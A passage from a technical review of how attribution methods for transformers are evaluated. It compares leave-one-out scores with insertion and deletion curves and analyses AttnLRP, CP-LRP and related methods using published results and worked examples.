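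This reason supports the claim for removing one token, but the curves measure the effect of removing many tokens together. Zhou and Shah measure probabilities and leave-one-out still scores well below LIME, which is a counterexample to the general argument. The claim is even weaker for Huang and Chan's own tests, which remove 5% of the tokens per step. In a review of 200 tokens, the first step removes ten, so neither curve includes an input with just one token missing.

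The experiments used two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on two sentiment datasets and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph. The scores measure how often the answer changed instead of how far its probability fell, so a higher deletion score and a lower insertion score are better here.

| Method | Llama deletion (higher is better) | Llama insertion (lower is better) | Mistral deletion (higher is better) | Mistral insertion (lower is better) |
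|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Attention | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.142 | 0.261 | 0.142 |
| Plain gradient | 0.246 | 0.152 | 0.259 | 0.140 |
| Random | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |

Value zeroing has the best average on only one of the four tests. Its worst results are on BoolQ, where its insertion score with Llama is 0.190, close to the 0.209 for random rankings and much worse than DeepLIFT's 0.099. Value zeroing is therefore a poor guide to the highest score available on the tests Huang and Chan ran. These results don't refute their claim about probabilities, because they had warned that the upper bound might weaken when a test counts how many answers change.

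### Whether only similar orders score well

Premise 3 holds under fairly strict conditions. As we saw earlier, in an additive model each wrongly ordered pair worsens the deletion area by the difference between the pair's two contributions, divided by the number of points n. If every two contributions differ by at least g, a ranking whose area is within e of the best therefore has at most ne/g pairs in the wrong order.

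For example, if five features contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, a ranking within 0.2 of the best area can have at most one pair in the wrong order, so its Kendall correlation with leave-one-out is at least 0.8. In the earlier five-feature example, where four contributions were nearly equal, a ranking that was also 0.2 from the best area had a Kendall correlation of −0.2. The guarantee also fails when features interact, because every order can then have the same area, as with the product of three features.

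Zhou and Shah also scored each method on the two metrics that leave-one-out solves, and on the share of words they had to remove, in ranked order, before the decision changed.

| Method | Δ | Spearman correlation with single removals | Decision changes when the top word goes | Share of words removed before the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched order | 0.720 | 0.438 | 25.0% | 25.2% |
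| LIME | 0.649 | 0.527 | 25.5% | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.369 | 23.0% | 36.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 0.369 | 16.9% | 39.6% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.469 | 1.000 | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| Plain gradient | 0.218 | 0.162 | 10.5% | 54.5% |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.004 | 3.4% | 72.3% |

Premise 3 fails on this classifier. Integrated gradients comes closest to leave-one-out on Δ, within 0.012, but its correlation with the single removals is only 0.369. Someone who chose a substitute by matching curve scores would pick integrated gradients over LIME, even though LIME agrees better with leave-one-out. SHAP has the same correlation as integrated gradients, although its Δ is 0.097 higher.

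Curve scores do carry some information about agreement. With leave-one-out itself excluded, the Pearson correlation between the first two columns is 0.97, mostly because random rankings and the plain gradient do badly on both. (The gradient score here is never negative, so it can't separate words that support the prediction from words that oppose it.) Among the other four methods the correlation is 0.63, but four points are too few to draw a conclusion from. A very low Δ might justify rejecting a method on this model, but a good Δ is little help in judging how closely the method follows leave-one-out.

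The methods agree better about the top of the ranking. With two classes, removing leave-one-out's top word changes the decision whenever removing some single word would, which is the case in 26.4% of sentences. Removing the searched order's top word changes the decision in 25.0%, so when a decisive word exists, the search nearly always ranks one first. Most of its disagreement with leave-one-out must come from lower ranks or from the other three-quarters of the sentences, where no single word is decisive.

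### Whether agreement implies a good curve

The converse claim is that a method which agrees with leave-one-out will have a good curve score. It holds for additive models and for others, such as logistic regression, in which every pair of features has a consistent order. Outside those cases, the simplest test is to score leave-one-out itself, which agrees with itself perfectly. On Zhou and Shah's classifier, it has a lower Δ than four of the other methods. Removing words in leave-one-out order changes the decision after about 8 words of an average sentence, compared with about 5 for the searched order. In the redundant model, leave-one-out does worse than a random order on both curves.

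So making a method more like leave-one-out may lower its curve score. If LIME's ranking matched leave-one-out exactly, its Δ on this classifier would drop from 0.649 to 0.469. In a benchmark that reported only Δ, LIME would then look worse even though it approximated leave-one-out better.

### Methods that optimise the curves

If a curve score defines a good attribution, it makes sense to search for the order that maximises that score. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) says that ordered search "directly optimizes the object that insertion and deletion replay". Several recent methods use this idea, mostly for images.

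In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) divide an image into regions and rank them with a method called LiMA. LiMA repeatedly adds the region that most increases an objective with four terms. The two terms with the largest weights measure how well the selected regions preserve the model's representation of the target, and how much of that representation is lost when those regions are removed. These are close to what insertion and deletion tests measure.

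For the first region LiMA selects, the removal term is that region's leave-one-out score, measured on the representation instead of the probability. For every later region, the term compares two inputs that both lack the regions already selected, so the ranking differs from the leave-one-out ranking whenever the selected regions interact with the remaining ones.

LiMA also fills in the bottom of the ranking as it goes, so for 49 regions it has to score 805 candidate sets instead of 1,225. Chen, Liang and colleagues report average improvements of 36.3% on insertion and 39.6% on deletion. They don't assume that adding a region always helps, or that regions have less effect as the set grows, so they don't guarantee that the search finds the best order.

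Another approach trains a network to produce good rankings, which avoids a new search for every image. But a small change in the attribution's scores usually leaves the order unchanged, so the curve score has no useful gradient for training. Ra-NEM, by Møller and colleagues, replaces the selection of the top k features with a smooth approximation and trains on randomly chosen values of k. On 1,000 images and four classifiers, its insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts an attribution for a new image without testing any changes to that image.

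Ra-NEM's theory relies on monotonicity, the earlier condition that each best set of features contains the next smaller one. The method doesn't require this in practice, and it wouldn't make the order match leave-one-out anyway. Suppose feature a alone gives an output of 1, b alone gives 0.9, both together give 1, and c always adds 0.5. The best sets are {a}, then {a, c}, then all three, so the condition holds and the best insertion order is a, c, b. But the leave-one-out scores of a, b and c are 0.1, 0 and 0.5, so c ranks first.

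*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a similar network, AHA, on both curves at once. AHA can improve its attribution with a few extra training steps on the image it is explaining. The table gives the paper's results for a vision transformer on 50,000 ImageNet images. TIS scores image patches by removing subsets of them, and MDA searches separately for each image's patch order with the best curve scores.

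| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, three extra steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 13.645 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.369 | 0.251 |

Optimising for the curves doesn't guarantee the best result, since TIS beats both MDA and the basic version of AHA. But AHA is clearly ahead with the extra steps, which optimise the curves on each image. Neither this comparison nor the one for Ra-NEM includes leave-one-out, so while they show that common methods' curve scores can be improved, they don't show how far leave-one-out is from the best score on these classifiers.

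### The Goodhart objection

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah consider two ways this could happen when an order is found by search. The search could exploit details of how Δ is computed, or it could exploit the model by finding words that change the output only in a few strange partial sentences.

Zhou and Shah's results on other metrics are evidence against the first possibility. The searched order needs the fewest removals to change the decision, and its top word does nearly as well as leave-one-out's. This evidence isn't very independent, because these metrics also remove words and measure the same model's output. They also tested a fourth metric, which checks whether the output rises steadily as words are inserted from least to most important. Random rankings scored best on it. A good ranking inserts the words that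 oppose the prediction first, so the output falls before it rises, and Zhou and Shah conclude that the metric is flawed.

To test whether the search exploits the model, they added random noise to each word's rank. If the order depended on a few chance combinations of words, the noise should sharply lower its scores. At the highest noise level, with a standard deviation of 4 ranks, two neighbouring words switch places about 43% of the time. The searched order's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than the other methods' but was still the best. Its scores also agreed more closely with human ratings of each word's positivity than any other method's except LIME's.

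Their most independent test uses models for which the important words are known in advance. They gave the training sentences random labels, so the original text could not help predict them, then added or replaced words according to the label. A model that predicts these labels well has to use the changed words. The table shows each method's precision, which is the share of its top k words that are label-related, where k is the number of label-related words.

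| Method | Word added, both labels | Sentence added, both labels | Sentence added, one label | Words replaced, both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched order | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Plain gradient | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

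The searched order is competitive throughout, which would be surprising if it were mostly exploiting quirks. It leads most clearly when only one label has an added sentence. Removing that sentence turns the input into a typical example of the other label, which is the kind of change that comprehensiveness measures. When both labels have an added sentence, the plain gradient does slightly better than the searched order despite its low Δ, so a method can find the right words without a good curve score. On the replaced words, leave-one-out does worse than every method except random. These words make up about a quarter of each sentence and all point to the same label, so removing one changes little.

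This is good evidence that the search works on short sentences, but an image with thousands of small features offers more ways to exploit a model. Schinagl and colleagues expected their network to exploit pixel-level artefacts if they trained it on single pixels. They ranked larger regions instead, varied the grid that defined them, and penalised isolated high scores. They still describe the curves as "proxy measures of explanation quality".

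*PhaseWin* (2026) gives evidence of a related problem by comparing a faster search with full greedy search on 27,000 pairs of results. Greedy search had an insertion area 4.10 points higher on average, but a small number of extreme cases produced much of that lead. In those cases, the division into small regions had split what the paper calls "noisy evidence" into fragments, and only the full search reliably found the decisive fragment. With larger regions, the faster search did as well as the full search. The model does respond to those fragments, so finding them is legitimate, but a method can raise its curve score by ranking pieces that depend on how the image was divided.

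The objection applies for anyone who wants to approximate leave-one-out, even if the searched order is an excellent explanation. The searched order has a higher Δ than LIME but a lower correlation with the single removals (0.438 against 0.527). This compares only one pair of methods on one model, but it shows that a method with a better curve score can be a worse approximation.

### Definitions and evaluations

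Zhou and Shah draw a more general conclusion, which they call the definition-evaluation duality. Any metric defines an attribution method, which picks the attribution with the highest score. Any attribution method can also be turned into a metric, such as the negative distance between a given attribution and the one the method produces. The curve scores and leave-one-out can therefore each serve as a definition or as a test, and each, used as a test, gives its highest score to the attribution it defines.

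They note that using an existing method as a metric looks circular, because it assumes the method is already the best explanation. As in the dispute over rank correlation, that objection doesn't apply to a claim that a method approximates leave-one-out. They propose judging an explanation by whether it helps people with a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation in a model. That would test usefulness better than either standard, but a useful explanation's scores could still differ greatly from leave-one-out's.

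## An experiment on relevance propagation in transformers

AttnLRP and CP-LRP pass an output score backward through a transformer in much the same way, except in the attention layers. Comparing them therefore shows how changing one part of a method affects its curve score and its correlation with leave-one-out (LOO). You et al. made this comparison in a paper for the November 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop. On one of their two text datasets, CP-LRP agreed much better with LOO, but AttnLRP had the better curve score.

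### How the two methods treat attention

An attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors called values, one per token. To set the weights for a token, the layer compares that token's query vector with every token's key vector. Each comparison gives a raw score z, and the softmax turns the raw scores into weights a that add up to 1. One component of the layer's output is then

O = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + ... + aₙvₙ.

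Suppose this component has received relevance R(O) from the layers above. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants, which makes O a linear function of the values, and gives each value its share:

R(vᵢ) = R(O) × aᵢvᵢ/O.

No relevance reaches the weights, the queries or the keys. AttnLRP gives each value half of that share and gives the other half to the weight aᵢ. It then passes the weights' relevance back through the softmax:

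R(zᵢ) = zᵢ × (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ × ΣR(aⱼ)).

Half of each raw score's relevance goes to the query and half to the key.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, justify the equal split by showing that it gives the Shapley values of a product with a baseline of zero. The loss of relevance in their softmax rule is deliberate. The softmax returns equal weights of 1/n even when every raw score is zero, so they treat part of its output as a constant that belongs to no token. Earlier versions of LRP assigned this part to the inputs to keep total relevance unchanged. In one question-answering example, that produced scores of around 10¹⁵, while those of AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

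CP-LRP avoids the problem by stopping at the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues object that this makes it less faithful, because it can't attribute anything to the queries and keys, which determine where the model attends.

A made-up attention layer with two tokens shows how both methods relate to leave-one-out. The layer's output, O, is also the model's output. Raw scores of 1.10 and 0 give the tokens weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 4 and 8, so O = 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. If we hide one token with the attention mask, the softmax gives all the weight to the other. Hiding token 1 therefore raises the output to 8, and hiding token 2 lowers it to 4.

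| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −3 | 1 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 2 |
| AttnLRP, through the values | 1.5 | 1 |
| AttnLRP, through the softmax | −0.41 | 0 |

Both methods rank token 1 first, but leave-one-out ranks it last. To see why, let Mᵢ be the weighted average of the other tokens' values, which is the output after we hide token i. Then

LOO(i) = aᵢ(vᵢ − Mᵢ).

CP-LRP gives aᵢvᵢ, which is how much a token adds to the sum. Leave-one-out measures how much more the token adds than the other tokens would if they were given its weight. The two are equal only when Mᵢ is zero.

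AttnLRP's softmax term does include the comparison with the other tokens. In this one-layer model, it equals LOO(i) × zᵢ(1 − aᵢ)/2. But the factor multiplying LOO(i) can be far from 1. It is close to zero for a token that has nearly all the weight, and negative for a token with a negative raw score. If two tokens both have raw scores of 10, the factor is 2.5 for each. So adding the softmax path could move an attribution closer to leave-one-out or further away, depending on the raw scores.

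### The curve results in the AttnLRP paper

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on an image transformer (ViT-B-16) and on the language model LLaMa 2-7b. They used Δ and removed tokens by setting their embeddings (the vectors that represent them) to zero. The table gives some of their results, and higher scores are better.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia |
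|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |

AttnLRP had the best score in all three columns, with standard errors between 0.02 and 0.13. But on the image model, most of its lead over the original CP-LRP came from the γ-rule. This rule reduces noise by giving more weight to contributions with the same sign as a neuron's output. When CP-LRP also used the rule, the gap shrank to about 2%. Achtibat and colleagues recommend bypassing the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters.

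They also replaced CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's, one type of layer at a time. On LLaMa 2, the attention rules raised Δ from 1.72 to 2.09 on IMDB and from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia, about half of the total improvement. The rest came from the rules for feed-forward layers that multiply two quantities together. The leave-one-out experiment used BERT, whose feed-forward layers have no such multiplication, so we should expect AttnLRP to have a smaller lead there.

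A second test used questions whose answers appear in a given text. On Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP's top-ranked token was part of the answer for 96% of the questions the model answered correctly, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, which has a simpler architecture, the figures were 94% and 91%. This test assumes the model relies only on the answer's tokens, which Achtibat and colleagues admit is not entirely accurate.

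None of these results measures agreement with leave-one-out. AtMan is the closest method in the table to leave-one-out, because it weakens the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect. It did slightly worse than random on IMDB. That fits the earlier finding that one-at-a-time removal can score poorly on the curves, but AtMan only scales down a token's raw attention scores and doesn't remove the token.

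### The comparison with leave-one-out

You et al. used two publicly available BERT-base sentiment classifiers, both 12-layer transformers, one trained on SST and the other on IMDB. They computed leave-one-out scores by masking one token at a time and recording the change in the predicted class's logit. For each text, they computed the Pearson correlation r between these scores and an attribution, then averaged r over the dataset.

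| Dataset | Method | LOO r | LeRF (higher is better) | MoRF (lower is better) | Δ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| SST | Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| SST | Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| IMDB | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |
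| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
| IMDB | Attention rollout | 0.04 | 2.85 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| IMDB | Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 1.98 | 2.70 | −0.72 |

On SST, AttnLRP, CP-LRP and leave-one-out have nearly the same Δ, but the correlation with leave-one-out is 0.22 for AttnLRP and a moderate 0.52 for CP-LRP. In a sentence with a correlation of exactly 0.52, a linear function of CP-LRP's scores would account for 27% of the variance in the leave-one-out scores. For AttnLRP, with a correlation of 0.22, it would account for 5%.

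The separate curves give more information than Δ. CP-LRP is closer than AttnLRP to leave-one-out on both LeRF and MoRF. It keeps the output higher than AttnLRP does when the least relevant tokens are removed first, but it also lowers the output less when the most relevant ones are removed first. These differences nearly cancel in Δ. A similar score on one curve doesn't imply similar attributions either. Integrated gradients has a MoRF area within 0.03 of leave-one-out's, but its correlation with leave-one-out is −0.05.

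On IMDB, both LRP methods have more than twice the Δ of leave-one-out, but their correlations with leave-one-out are only about 0.25. You et al. write in their introduction that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on insertion and deletion metrics but approximates leave-one-out better. This is true on SST, but on IMDB CP-LRP has the higher Δ, and its correlation is only 0.01 higher. They suggest that the improvement may be smaller on IMDB because its longer texts contain more correlated features, but they don't test this.

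Δ still separates the LRP methods from rollout and integrated gradients, which do badly on both measures. As in Zhou and Shah's experiment, a very low curve score suggested poor agreement with leave-one-out, but correlations could vary widely when the score was high.

### Splitting products equally

The first of two explanations that You and colleagues offer for the poor agreement is AttnLRP's equal split. This rule gives different attributions for different groupings of the same product, as the earlier example of x₁x₂x₃ showed. Attention contains a similar product of queries, keys and values, but the softmax sits between the two multiplications, so we can't regroup them in an ordinary transformer.

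You et al. trained an attention network without a softmax to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels and treated each of the 196 pixels as a token. They compared two versions of the network with the same weights. One multiplies the queries by the keys first, and the other multiplies the keys by the values first. Both versions give the same output for every image and reach 85% accuracy.

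| Method | Agreement between the two versions (r) | LOO r, one version | LOO r, other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

AttnLRP's scores depended on the order of multiplication, as the theory predicts. (The paper labels the two orders inconsistently, so we can't tell which one produced 0.07.) But this dependence accounts for little of the disagreement with leave-one-out. The scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, so both could still have had a correlation of up to √((1 + 0.79)/2), or about 0.95, with leave-one-out. Their actual correlations with leave-one-out were close to zero, so most of the error must come from something both versions share.

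The equal split may still be the cause, since it can misallocate relevance in both versions. The experiment doesn't show this, because it includes no other LRP rule on the same network. A rule that passes all relevance through the values, as CP-LRP does, would have been an informative comparison. The result does show that AttnLRP can fail to match leave-one-out in a network without softmax.

### Passing relevance through the softmax

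The second explanation is that the softmax rule introduces errors. You et al. describe two kinds, one of which is a structural bias. When all the raw scores are equal, the softmax still produces uniform weights, and they argue that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over tokens that may not matter.

The softmax rule itself doesn't behave this way, because it multiplies each term by its raw score and so passes nothing on when every raw score is zero. Relevance can still spread to unimportant tokens through the values, but CP-LRP uses that path too. In the two-token example, if both values were 4, hiding either token would change nothing, yet CP-LRP would give them scores of 3 and 1. Structural bias could therefore plausibly explain why both methods differ from leave-one-out, but it is a poor explanation for why CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out better.

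The other kind, linearisation error, is more convincing. The softmax rule uses the slope of the softmax at the current raw scores, which describes the effect of a small change. Masking a token is a large change because it takes the token's weight to zero. The factor zᵢ(1 − aᵢ)/2 in the two-token example is one form of this error.

The main evidence for a softmax problem is that correlation rises on SST when we replace AttnLRP with CP-LRP. But CP-LRP drops the softmax rule, the equal split between weights and values, and the later split between queries and keys all at once. Removing the first split also doubles the relevance that goes to the values. In a real transformer, a residual connection carries each token's vector around every attention layer, so the doubling changes the balance between the two routes. You and your colleagues acknowledge that the gap reflects both the softmax rule and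 the split. To separate the two effects, we could keep the equal split but discard the half that goes to the weights.

### Changing one layer at a time

You et al. also applied CP-LRP's treatment to only some of BERT's layers and kept AttnLRP in the others. They did this for each layer alone, the first k layers, and the last k layers. The table shows some of the 36 variants.

| Layers with CP-LRP's treatment | SST r | SST Δ | IMDB r | IMDB Δ |
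|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 6.38 |
| 1 to 8 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 6.33 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 6.49 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, the increase in correlation comes almost entirely from the second half of the network. Changing layers 7 to 12 raises r to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from changing all twelve. Changing layers 1 to 4 adds only 0.02. Layer 10 has the largest effect of any single layer. This supports the paper's claim that the problem is mainly in the middle and later layers.

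On IMDB, by contrast, changing the first seven, eight or nine layers produces the highest correlation, 0.30, while changing the last two lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. AttnLRP's treatment of those two layers improves agreement with leave-one-out, although it lowers Δ.

You and your colleagues describe the largest gains as "consistent across both metrics". Layer 10 on SST fits this description, since changing it raises both r and Δ. To test the claim more widely, we can calculate the correlation between r and Δ across the twelve variants in each series. If the two measures improved together, these correlations would be clearly positive.

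| Series of twelve variants | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| First k layers | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| Last k layers | −0.27 | 0.51 |
| Each layer alone | 0.16 | −0.73 |

Four of the six correlations are negative. The 0.16 also depends on layer 10, and without that layer the correlation between r and Δ in that series is −0.31. So the paper's numbers don't support a general claim that better agreement with leave-one-out comes with a better curve score.

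They don't establish the opposite either. Neighbouring variants in the first two series share most of their layers, so twelve variants give much less information than twelve independent methods would. On IMDB, r ranges only from 0.20 to 0.30, and rounding to two decimals affects the result.

The −0.70 on SST arises because the CP-LRP variants that agree more with leave-one-out score worse on the deletion test. As CP-LRP's treatment extends from the first layer to all twelve, the MoRF area rises from 0.05 to 0.22, towards leave-one-out's 0.33. The correlation between this area and r across the series is 0.88. We should expect this pattern, since leave-one-out itself has a mediocre deletion curve.

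### Limits of the experiment

The tables give no standard errors, and some of the differences in Δ on SST are small. AttnLRP leads leave-one-out by 0.05, while changing only layer 12 raises AttnLRP's Δ by 0.08, and changing all twelve layers instead of layers 2 to 12 lowers it by 0.19 without affecting r. It is safer to conclude that AttnLRP does about as well as leave-one-out on SST than that it does better. The difference in r between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is much larger, and r rises fairly steadily as more layers change, so that difference is probably not due to chance.

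The normalisation is a more serious concern. You et al. normalise each attribution before calculating r, and dividing by a negative total would reverse the sign of r for that sentence. If a method's true correlation were 0.52 on every sentence, reversing the sign on 29% of them would lower the average to 0.22, the value for AttnLRP. AttnLRP loses relevance in the softmax, so its totals could be negative more often than CP-LRP's.

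There is no direct evidence that this happened. If the curves used the normalised scores, AttnLRP's good curves show that its ranking isn't reversed on most sentences. But the leave-one-out scores for a text can also have a negative total, which would reverse the sign of r for every method on that text. If the curves used normalised scores, a negative total would also lower leave-one-out's Δ, which might explain some of its poor result on IMDB. The code is public, so someone could settle the question by recalculating r from the unscaled scores.

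The results for integrated gradients are another reason to check. Zhou and Shah found a Spearman correlation of 0.369 between integrated gradients and single-word removals on SST, while You and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of −0.05. The experiments used different models, removal rules and outputs (a probability and a logit), so the results needn't match, but the difference between moderate agreement and none is large enough to need an explanation.

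On IMDB, r and Δ also use different features. You et al. computed leave-one-out for single tokens but removed blocks of 16 consecutive tokens for the curves, to save computation. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so a method ranks at most 32 blocks for each curve. A method could rank blocks well while scoring single tokens poorly. For example, if all 16 tokens in a block had the same leave-one-out score and the method's errors were independent, a correlation of 0.25 for tokens would rise to 0.72 for the blocks' total scores.

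The blocks may also put leave-one-out at a disadvantage, since its single-token scores needn't add up to the effect of removing a whole block. The low Δ of 3.14 shows that single-token scores poorly predict the effect of removing blocks. Removing one block at a time would be a fairer reference, but we can't tell how well it would have done. SST doesn't have this problem because both measures use single tokens there.

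You et al. do not report a rank correlation, so AttnLRP's ranking could be closer to leave-one-out's than its Pearson correlation of 0.22 suggests. They acknowledge that the masking that defines their reference may produce inputs unlike the training data.

The name CP-LRP may refer to different sets of rules. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations, including the one from *XAI for Transformers*, used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not the feed-forward ones. In the layer experiment, using CP-LRP's treatment in all twelve layers gives exactly the results listed for CP-LRP, so the version tested there probably shares AttnLRP's rules everywhere else. Its correlation of 0.52 may not apply to other software called CP-LRP.

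### Later versions of LRP

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that AttnLRP and CP-LRP both leave out each token's position. A transformer needs separate information about word order, called a positional encoding, and some of the output's relevance flows to it. Their method, PA-LRP, recovers this relevance. When a model adds a position vector to each token's embedding, PA-LRP divides the relevance between the two in proportion to their contributions. When a model instead rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, PA-LRP assigns relevance to the rotations in every layer.

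PA-LRP keeps AttnLRP's rules for the tokens' content and adds positional relevance to the result. Bakish and colleagues also tested the positional part alone. The table gives their areas under the activation curve, where higher is better, for the version of the test they call "generation".

| Relevance included | LLaMa 2-7B, IMDB | LLaMa 3-8B, multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Content only (AttnLRP) | 0.779 | 0.365 |
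| Position only | 0.771 | 0.374 |
| Both (PA-LRP) | 0.796 | 0.377 |

The methods in the first two rows use different parts of the model's input. Bakish and colleagues describe the two signals as complementary, yet their areas differ by less than 0.01. In example images, the positional maps cover whole objects, while AttnLRP's highlight a few patches. This looks like another case of different attributions with similar curve scores, although the paper doesn't give a correlation between the attributions.

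The image results also depend on which pixels are removed first. With small, medium and large versions of the DeiT image transformer, PA-LRP beat AttnLRP in all six comparisons that removed the least relevant pixels first, but in only three of the six that removed the most relevant ones first.

Bakish and colleagues evaluate PA-LRP with removal tests and with a test of how well its maps outline objects. They don't report a correlation with leave-one-out in these experiments. PA-LRP adds up only the positive contributions to each token, so it can't give a negative score to a token whose removal would raise the output. This probably limits how well its scores correlate with leave-one-out.

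*DynamicLRP*, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), applies LRP to the graph of operations that software already builds to calculate gradients, so researchers don't have to write a new implementation for each architecture. Using this graph doesn't by itself make the scores independent of the order of multiplication, since different orders produce different graphs.

You and colleagues suggest treating a whole attention block as one step, instead of passing relevance through each multiplication and the softmax separately. In the two-token example, such a rule could reproduce leave-one-out exactly, because

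LOO(i) = aᵢ(vᵢ − O)/(1 − aᵢ),

and every number on the right is available from the ordinary run of the model. The formula gives −3 and 1 without masking anything. These scores add up to −2 instead of the output of 5, so the rule would have to abandon conservation. It is also exact for only one layer, and errors could still build up over the twelve layers of BERT.

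## How the removal rule and the choice of test change the result

Changing the removal rule or the test can change which features seem to matter and which attribution method seems best, even if the model stays the same. Some of the gap between leave-one-out and the insertion and deletion curves may therefore come from how researchers set up the comparison.

### Changing the baseline

The earlier model of a person's capital was 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 and $1,000 invested. The leave-one-out order reversed when we reset investments to typical amounts ($98,000 and $500) instead of zero. If those amounts are the means over all customers, the order that gives the lower (better) deletion area also reverses.

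| | Baseline of zero | Baseline of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score, investment 1 | 105,000 | 2,100 |
| Leave-one-out score, investment 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Deletion area, investment 1 removed first | 41,667 | 111,933 |
| Deletion area, investment 2 removed first | 73,333 | 110,967 |

Under either rule, the leave-one-out order is the best deletion order, as it must be for an additive model.

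But suppose someone computes leave-one-out scores with a baseline of zero and then draws the deletion curve with the mean. Leave-one-out gives the worse of the two possible orders, so it scores below a random ranking, while integrated gradients with the mean as its baseline would get the best possible score. This wouldn't show that leave-one-out is a poor guide to the model, because the leave-one-out scores and the curve measure the effects of different changes to the input. The comparison is fair only if leave-one-out and the curves use the same removal rule. They should also use the same feature size, unlike in the IMDB experiment, which scored single tokens but removed blocks of 16.

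### Six methods on a linear model

*Back to the Baseline* works out what six attribution methods give for any linear model with weights wᵢ and a constant b. The table uses a baseline of zero.

| Method | Score of feature i |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | wᵢ |
| SmoothGrad | wᵢ |
| Gradient times input | wᵢxᵢ |
| Occlusion | wᵢxᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | wᵢxᵢ |
| RISE | b + ½(Σwⱼxⱼ + wᵢxᵢ) |

The paper gives the integrated gradients attribution as half of wᵢxᵢ, but the factor of one half looks like a mistake, because a linear model's gradient is constant. It doesn't change the order of the features.

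RISE averages the output over random masks that keep feature i and keep each of the other features half the time. Its scores are half the leave-one-out scores plus a constant, so their Pearson correlation with leave-one-out is 1. The scores can still be far from the leave-one-out values. RISE gives the two investments 110,000 and 62,500, while leave-one-out gives them 105,000 and 10,000.

With a baseline of zero, the last four methods in the table all produce the best deletion order. The paper also claims that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal if removing a feature means adding a random number between 0 and 1 to it. This seems backwards. The added number averages ½, so removing feature i raises the output by wᵢ/2 on average. To keep the deletion curve low, we should therefore remove the feature with the smallest weight first, but the plain gradient starts with the largest. If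 the added number averaged zero, no removal would change a linear model's average output, so all orders would tie.

The paper's broader point still holds after this correction, because the best order depends on the removal rule. The error doesn't affect the paper's experiments either, since their noise baselines replace pixels instead of adding to them.

### Rankings under eleven baselines

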